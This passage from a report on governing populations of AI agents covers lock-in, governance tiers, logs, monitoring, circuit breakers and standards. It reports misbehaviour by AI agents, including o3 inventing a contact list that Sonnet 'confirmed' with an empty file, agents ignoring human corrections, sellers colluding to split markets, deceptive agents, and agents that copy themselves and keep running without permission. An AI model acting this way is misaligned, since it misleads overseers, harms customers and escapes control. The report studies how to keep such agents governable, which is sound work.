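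Wikipedia came closer to undoing an established population in 2013, when a central database took over from the bots that had maintained links between its language editions for years. Wikipedia could end the bots' role because the database did the same job. The bots also had a narrow task and worked within one organisation's rules. Replacing agents that handle payments, purchases and staffing for thousands of companies would take many different systems, and no single organisation could install them all.

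### Three kinds of irreversibility

Warnings about lock-in often combine claims of very different strength. For example, *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artficial Intelligence* (2025) defines lock-in as a past choice that makes alternatives inaccessible. Alternatives could be inaccessible because they are too expensive, because nobody can organise the change, or because they no longer exist.

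The best-supported claim is that established agents would be *hard to reverse*. Arthur's model explains how the difficulty can grow, and users' reaction to losing GPT-4o shows that they may resist even when they have a substitute. But the evidence doesn't establish how hard a large agent population would be to reverse.

A population is *practically irreversible* if people know how to remove it but can't realistically do so. They may be unable to afford the transition or to get enough others to take part. Copies of a model can already be hard to withdraw in this sense. Jedlička contrasts models that a company runs on its own computers with open-weight models, which anyone can download. A company can switch off the former, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but it can't make thousands of strangers delete their copies of the latter. (The same copies protect users from a sudden withdrawal like that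 of GPT-4o.)

An agent population that is dangerous to shut down suddenly may still be possible to withdraw gradually. Suppose a hospital could survive two weeks without its agents but would need three years to train enough people to replace them. Switching off all the agents tomorrow would be a disaster, but the hospital could keep them running while it trained a third of the replacements each year. A gradual withdrawal might still fail if nobody was left to teach the newcomers, if competitors took the hospital's patients, or if the people in charge preferred to keep the agents. Arguments about gradual disempowerment depend on some obstacle of this kind, and no withdrawal so far has tested whether one would arise.

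A change is *irreversible in principle* if no action could undo it, no matter how much money or effort people spent. Human extinction would qualify, but dependence on agents does not, because people can relearn skills and rebuild institutions. Some information, however, can be lost for good. If nobody measures how well a hospital or a market works before agents arrive, nobody can make those measurements afterwards.

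## Can rules and infrastructure keep agent populations governable?

Rules and infrastructure can probably keep agents governable where somebody has the power to enforce the rules. A company has that power over its own agents, and a marketplace has some of it over everyone who trades there. Nobody has it on the open internet, and in 2026 most of the infrastructure that might compensate for its absence did not exist. There is little evidence in any of these settings that particular measures work, though one experiment found that automatic sanctions sharply reduced collusion between language-model sellers, while a written ban barely reduced it.

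### Who can act

Reid and colleagues sort agent populations into three tiers by the minimum rules that bind any two agents in them. Under *singular governance*, one organisation controls every agent. Under *federated governance*, several organisations accept common rules, which they negotiate themselves or take from a marketplace. In *open environments*, no rules bind all agents.

| | One owner | Several owners under agreed rules | Open environment |
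|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop an agent | Its owner | Its owner; the operator can exclude it | Its owner, if anyone can find them |
| Who can see the whole population | The owner | The operator, if members share records | Nobody |
| Who can test the agents together | The owner | The members, jointly | Nobody |
| Why trust another agent | The owner chose it | Its owner accepted the rules | Only what each party can check |

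A company may be wrong about whether its agent will deal with other agents. If it builds a customer-service agent for people and a customer sends an agent instead, the population now includes an agent that the company doesn't control.

### One owner

A single owner can set every agent's permissions, read all the records and switch everything off. Much good practice is similar to managing staff. Each agent gets only the permissions its task needs, no agent can both propose and approve a large payment, and a named person is responsible for each agent. Stopping an agent must also stop any helpers it has started, which might otherwise keep running unsupervised.

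Human reviewers may still be too slow to keep up with agents' requests for approval. If 20 agents each make a request every three minutes, they make 400 an hour, while a reviewer who spends a minute on each can handle 60. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load per reviewer, pausing less important agents when the queue exceeds it, and letting software approve minor, reversible actions. Managers can also insert known errors into the queue and count how many the reviewers catch.

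Corrections don't always work either. In mid-2025, four agents in AI Village, a public experiment, were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list was real. People repeatedly told them it wasn't, but the agents searched for four days, until a person ended the search. Reid and colleagues suggest labelling each file with who made it and on what evidence, which would have shown that Sonnet had created the empty file rather than found an existing list.

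The agents in AI Village came from several companies. Mixing models like this is supposed to stop one flaw from affecting every agent, but different models can share flaws. Reid and colleagues cite Kim and colleagues' comparison of more than 350 models, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. An owner who wants useful variety therefore has to test the models on the same problems and choose models that fail on different ones. Variety can still limit the damage from a fault in one model. If four models each run a quarter of the agents and a bad update disables one model, the other three quarters of the agents keep working.

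### Several owners under agreed rules

Once agents deal with other companies' agents, no company can inspect the whole population or reverse a deal by itself. Even a standard order form may not prevent misunderstandings. In an example from Reid and colleagues, one agent orders 18 bags of coffee for 7 March, and the supplier's agent reads the same form as 18 crates for 3 July. The companies have to agree on what each field means as well as its format.

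*Verifiable identity* lets an agent prove whom it works for. An issuer checks the owner and gives the agent a digital credential that anyone can verify. The agent uses the credential to sign its messages. For this to be useful, every running copy needs its own credential, each credential must be traceable to a person or company that can answer for the agent, and the issuer must be able to cancel credentials.

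*Joined, tamper-evident logs* let investigators follow a task from one company to the next. Each company records what its agents did and signs its part of the record. Often, each new entry includes a fingerprint (a hash) of the previous one, so if someone changes an old entry, it no longer matches its fingerprint. The companies also need matching task numbers and agent identities to join their records. A signature stops a company from later claiming that it gave a different account, but doesn't prove that the account is true.

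In *joint testing*, members run their agents together in a copy of the shared market before using them in the real one. The members must supply the agents they intend to use and repeat the tests when those agents change. A company that can't arrange this can build imitations of the other agents, but the results then depend on how well it guesses their design.

*Population-level monitoring* looks for patterns that no member can see alone, such as many sellers raising prices together. It needs data from all members and a good sense of normal behaviour, since a rise in costs could produce the same pattern. Suppose an operator monitors 1,000 markets, five of which have colluding sellers. A detector that catches 80% of collusion and wrongly flags 1% of honest markets would find four real cases and raise about ten false alarms. An alarm would justify an investigation, but automatic suspension would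 mostly punish honest sellers.

### Fines for colluding sellers

In January 2026 Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues tested public rules and sanctions in a Cournot market, where sellers choose quantities and prices fall as total output rises. Their paper, *Institutional AI: Governing LLM Collusion in Multi-Agent Cournot Markets via Public Governance Graphs*, built on *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, in which two sellers divided two goods between them. There, the price of each good was 100 minus half the total quantity of that good. One seller might make the first good for 40 a unit and the second for 50, while the other seller's costs are reversed. If they compete, each good sells for about 63 and each seller earns about 1,444 a round. If each makes only the good it can produce more cheaply and limits output to 60 units, the price rises to 70 and each earns 1,800.

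Dividing the market is therefore worth about 356 a round to each seller. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a condition for deterring it:

pS ≥ Δπ

Here Δπ is the extra profit from colluding, p is the chance that evidence of collusion triggers a sanction, and S is the expected loss from that sanction. If p is 50% each round, S must be at least 711.

The experiment used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in six pairings, three with two copies of one model and three with different models. It compared three conditions, with 90 runs each: no rules, a written ban on collusion in the sellers' prompts, and public rules that a program enforced. The program applied fixed thresholds to the sellers' output. It began with a warning, then imposed fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, and could suspend a seller. Sellers that stopped dividing the market could earn credits to reduce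 their penalties.

| Result | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |

Enforcement lowered the average score by about 1.3 standard deviations compared with no rules, a large effect. Scores fell in all six pairings. If enforcement made no difference, all six would move in the same direction only about 3% of the time. The written ban, however, coincided with more collusion between two copies of GPT-5 Mini, whose average score rose from 2.93 to 3.60.

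The threat of penalties alone rarely stopped sellers from breaking the rules. The program acted against sellers in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions in total. Sellers under enforcement also received a notice every round about their status and how to recover it, so the main comparison can't separate the effect of the fines from that of the reminders. A further condition with notices but no fines could distinguish the two effects.

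It is also unclear how much customers would have gained. The program looked for concentrated and specialised production, and the researchers scored collusion with similar measures, so sellers could have improved their scores without cutting prices much. Total profits were 16% lower than without rules, but the fines could explain part of the drop.

Mixing models did not help. Without rules, mixed pairs averaged a score of 3.22, compared with 2.98 for identical pairs. Using different models may reduce shared mistakes without making competitors less willing to divide a market.

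The experiment is good evidence that enforcement can work where an operator knows who the sellers are, sees everything they produce and can take their money. But its market had only two sellers, and no newcomers could enter. Enforcement would be harder with many sellers and incomplete records.

### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically pauses or slows activity when a measured quantity crosses a limit. An owner can apply one to a single agent by capping its spending or requests. In Anthropic's queue experiment, a cap of one request per second would have cut a program's requests from about 108,000 an hour to 3,600. An operator can also apply a circuit breaker to a whole market, slowing it at one limit and stopping it at another.

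Stock markets offer the most experience with pauses. A five-second pause helped to end the fall in futures prices in May 2010. Market-wide rules introduced afterwards in the United States stop trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index has fallen 7% in a day, and again at 13%, and close the market at 20%. The 7% limit was reached on four days in March 2020, and the index did not fall 13% on any of them. The pauses may have calmed traders, but nobody knows what the index would have done without them.

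China fared much worse in January 2016. Its new rule paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 4 January, the rule's first day in force, and again on 7 January, prices fell to the second limit within minutes of reopening. Regulators then suspended the rule. Economists describe a "magnet effect", in which traders who fear a closure hurry to sell first, pushing prices towards the limit. China's limits were only two percentage points apart, which left little room for trading between them. But the market was already falling, so the rule may not have caused most of the drop.

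Pauses can also disrupt connected markets. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges automatically paused trading in individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times. Traders then had trouble keeping the funds' prices in line with the prices of the shares the funds held. Agent populations may have many such connections, and some of their work is harder to pause than share trading. A hospital that paused its scheduling agents, for example, would need another way to schedule patients.

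### When a delay helps

Following Hadfield and Koh, Reid and colleagues propose compulsory delays between an agent's decision and its effect on the market. They expect the delays to give people time to respond and to dampen feedback loops. Delays could do both, but they can also make a feedback loop worse.

People can intervene only if the delay is longer than the time they need to notice a problem, decide what to do and cancel the transaction. If an alarm takes 10 minutes, a decision takes 15 and cancellation takes 5, a one-hour delay is enough but a 20-minute delay is too short. At 10,000 orders an hour, a one-hour delay leaves 10,000 orders waiting, of which one person could check about 60, so that person would need a way to cancel whole groups of orders. A delay also helps only if somebody is watching. The two booksellers' programs left hours between price changes, and their price spiral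 still continued for weeks.

The earlier example of two suppliers and 1,000 shopping agents shows how a delay can cause harm. Each extra customer still adds 2 cents to a supplier's relative price. Suppose each dollar of difference in price now attracts 120 more customers to the cheaper supplier than to the other, and a random half of the agents reconsider each hour. Then:

next price gap = 0.5 × current gap − 1.2 × gap the agents acted on

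The 0.5 represents the half of the agents that stay where they are, and 1.2 is half of 120 × 0.02. Without a delay, agents act on the current gap, so each gap is 0.7 times the size of the last and in the opposite direction. With a one-hour delay, they act on the gap from an hour earlier. In the table, prices start equal, then a disturbance pushes them $1 apart.

| Hours after the disturbance | Gap without a delay | Gap with a one-hour delay |
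|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| 3 | −$0.34 | −$1.08 |
| 5 | −$0.17 | $1.59 |
| 7 | −$0.08 | −$1.87 |
| 10 | $0.03 | $2.10 |
| 12 | $0.01 | −$3.03 |

Because of the delay, agents keep sending customers to a supplier that is no longer cheaper, and a market that would have settled on its own swings more and more widely.

A delay can be useful if the swings would grow anyway. Suppose all the agents reconsider together and each gap is 1.2 times the size of the one before. Without a delay, a $1 gap reaches the $20 maximum in about 17 hours. A one-hour delay doubles this to about 34 hours, giving people more time to step in. If the gaps would shrink even when all the agents reconsider together, no delay can make the swings grow in this model, but a delay does make them take longer to die out.

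Market operators can avoid much of the harm by delaying payment but not information. Suppliers could adjust prices as soon as agents place orders, instead of when the orders clear, and agents could check the price again before committing. The operator should also release each order after its own delay, because releasing them all on the hour would make the agents act in unison. Even so, delays seem better suited to large, infrequent commitments, such as buying servers, than to frequent purchases that respond to small price changes.

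### Open environments

A company that sends agents onto the open internet has two main choices, according to Reid and colleagues. It can restrict an agent so tightly that even a hostile stranger can't make it do much damage, for example by letting it only answer questions from an approved catalogue. This is safer but gives up much of what makes agents useful. Alternatively, the company can let a more capable agent deal with others that follow the same voluntary standards. Reid and colleagues call this *polycentric governance*, meaning several independent authorities with none above them.

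Agents can't safely rely on their own judgement of strangers. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment with the party game Werewolf in which agents playing the deceivers won 70% of games. Competent human players find the game roughly balanced. In another study, adding one persuasive adversary to a debate reduced the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. These tasks are artificial, but the results support treating every unknown agent as a possible adversary.

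The technical standards for verifiable identity are mature, but no widely trusted organisation issues credentials to agents. Websites had a similar problem until Let's Encrypt, a free and automated service, made the certificates behind secure connections available to nearly everyone. Nobody has the authority or funding to do the same for agents. Companies that run agent platforms can identify their own agents, but have little reason to identify those that people run on their own computers. Cancelling a credential is also difficult, because no central body is in contact with everyone who might rely on it. Credentials that expire quickly reduce the problem, but agents that run for months must then keep renewing them.

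Reputation systems depend on identity, since a record is of little use if nobody knows whose conduct it describes. They also need honest reports of bad experiences, but language models that summarise feedback tend to overweight praise. Reid and colleagues found no working system that solved both problems.

The obstacle for monitoring and circuit breakers is that no single operator handles the dealings between all the agents on the internet. A marketplace operator can observe the dealings on its own platform, but stopping a fault that spreads through several marketplaces and tool libraries would require their operators to act together. As of August 2026, nobody had brought them together to plan for this, and it was unclear whether the law would protect an operator that interrupted other people's business to stop a wider failure.

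The infrastructure may also change as agents use it. Reid and colleagues cite evidence that the share of agent tools with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. A test that represents the environment well today could soon be out of date. Reid and colleagues also discuss agents that copy themselves and keep running without permission, which no authority could shut down everywhere. They acknowledge that agents have not taken over or rebuilt their own infrastructure at scale.

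Parts of the open internet can become more orderly without a single authority. Mastercard's Agent Pay, for example, launched in Australia in January 2026 and lets shops and banks recognise when an agent has made a purchase. If enough useful services required agents to be identified, many owners would have a reason to identify theirs, but agents that didn't need those services would remain unidentified.

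### What standards and laws require

By late 2026 most of the rules written specifically for agents were voluntary. Singapore's government had published a governance framework for agents, and Australia's cyber security agency and its partners had published advice on adopting agents. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, requires logs of agents' actions, but only from companies that adopt it.

The American standards agency NIST started a programme for agents in early 2026. Its *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* says NIST wants people to adopt agents with confidence, and wants agents to act securely for their users and work with one another. The programme's page, *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, describes support for open protocols and industry-led standards. NIST also holds technical meetings and looks for gaps in existing standards. This work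 could help with the shortage of common identity systems, but companies can ignore standards that no law or contract requires.

Existing laws still apply to the owners of agents. A company can't escape a contract or a privacy law by using an agent, but courts and regulators have yet to work out how to apply many general rules to what agents do. Harm is especially hard to address in law when it results from many actions that are each reasonable, because there may be no single party to sue.

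The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring some of these measures. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues point to its emphasis on traceability, documentation and managing risk throughout a system's life. Its duties for high-risk systems include logging and human oversight, but the EU postponed these duties, and they did not yet apply in October 2026. Because they cover each system separately, a company could comply without anyone monitoring how its agents interact with other companies' agents.

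### What governance costs

Combined logs can reveal what people buy, whom they deal with and what they are willing to pay. Some checks can be done without exposing this information. An agent can prove that its owner has enough money without revealing the balance. In a 2025 trial, 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. Investigators may still need the details after an accident, so the members have to decide in advance who can see them and for how long.

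Fixed costs fall hardest on small developers. If joint testing costs $50,000 a year, a company with a million customers pays 5 cents per customer and one with 1,000 pays $50. Free shared testing and credentials would reduce this gap, but somebody would have to fund them. Lighter rules for agents with small budgets and few permissions would also help, though many such agents can cause a large problem together.

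Whoever issues identities or runs the shared records also gains power. A marketplace could use safety rules to exclude competitors, and a government could use identities to track its critics. Several issuers, independent audits and a right of appeal would make such abuses harder. But dividing control among several organisations can slow an emergency response, because more of them have to agree on when to stop the agents.

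These costs are some reason to wait until the harms are clearer. Companies had rarely connected their agents deliberately by mid-2026, and rules based on today's agents could fit later ones badly. An early identity standard could itself become entrenched, as in Arthur's model. Reid and colleagues reply that shared infrastructure is cheaper to build while the population is still forming, and may be impossible to add later.

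Waiting is easiest to justify for measures that are expensive or hard to reverse, such as compulsory credentials for every agent. It is much harder to justify for logs, failure reports and measurements of how organisations perform before they adopt agents. Reid and colleagues point out that companies usually discover failures internally and don't publish them. If that continues, the harms could grow without being any better understood.
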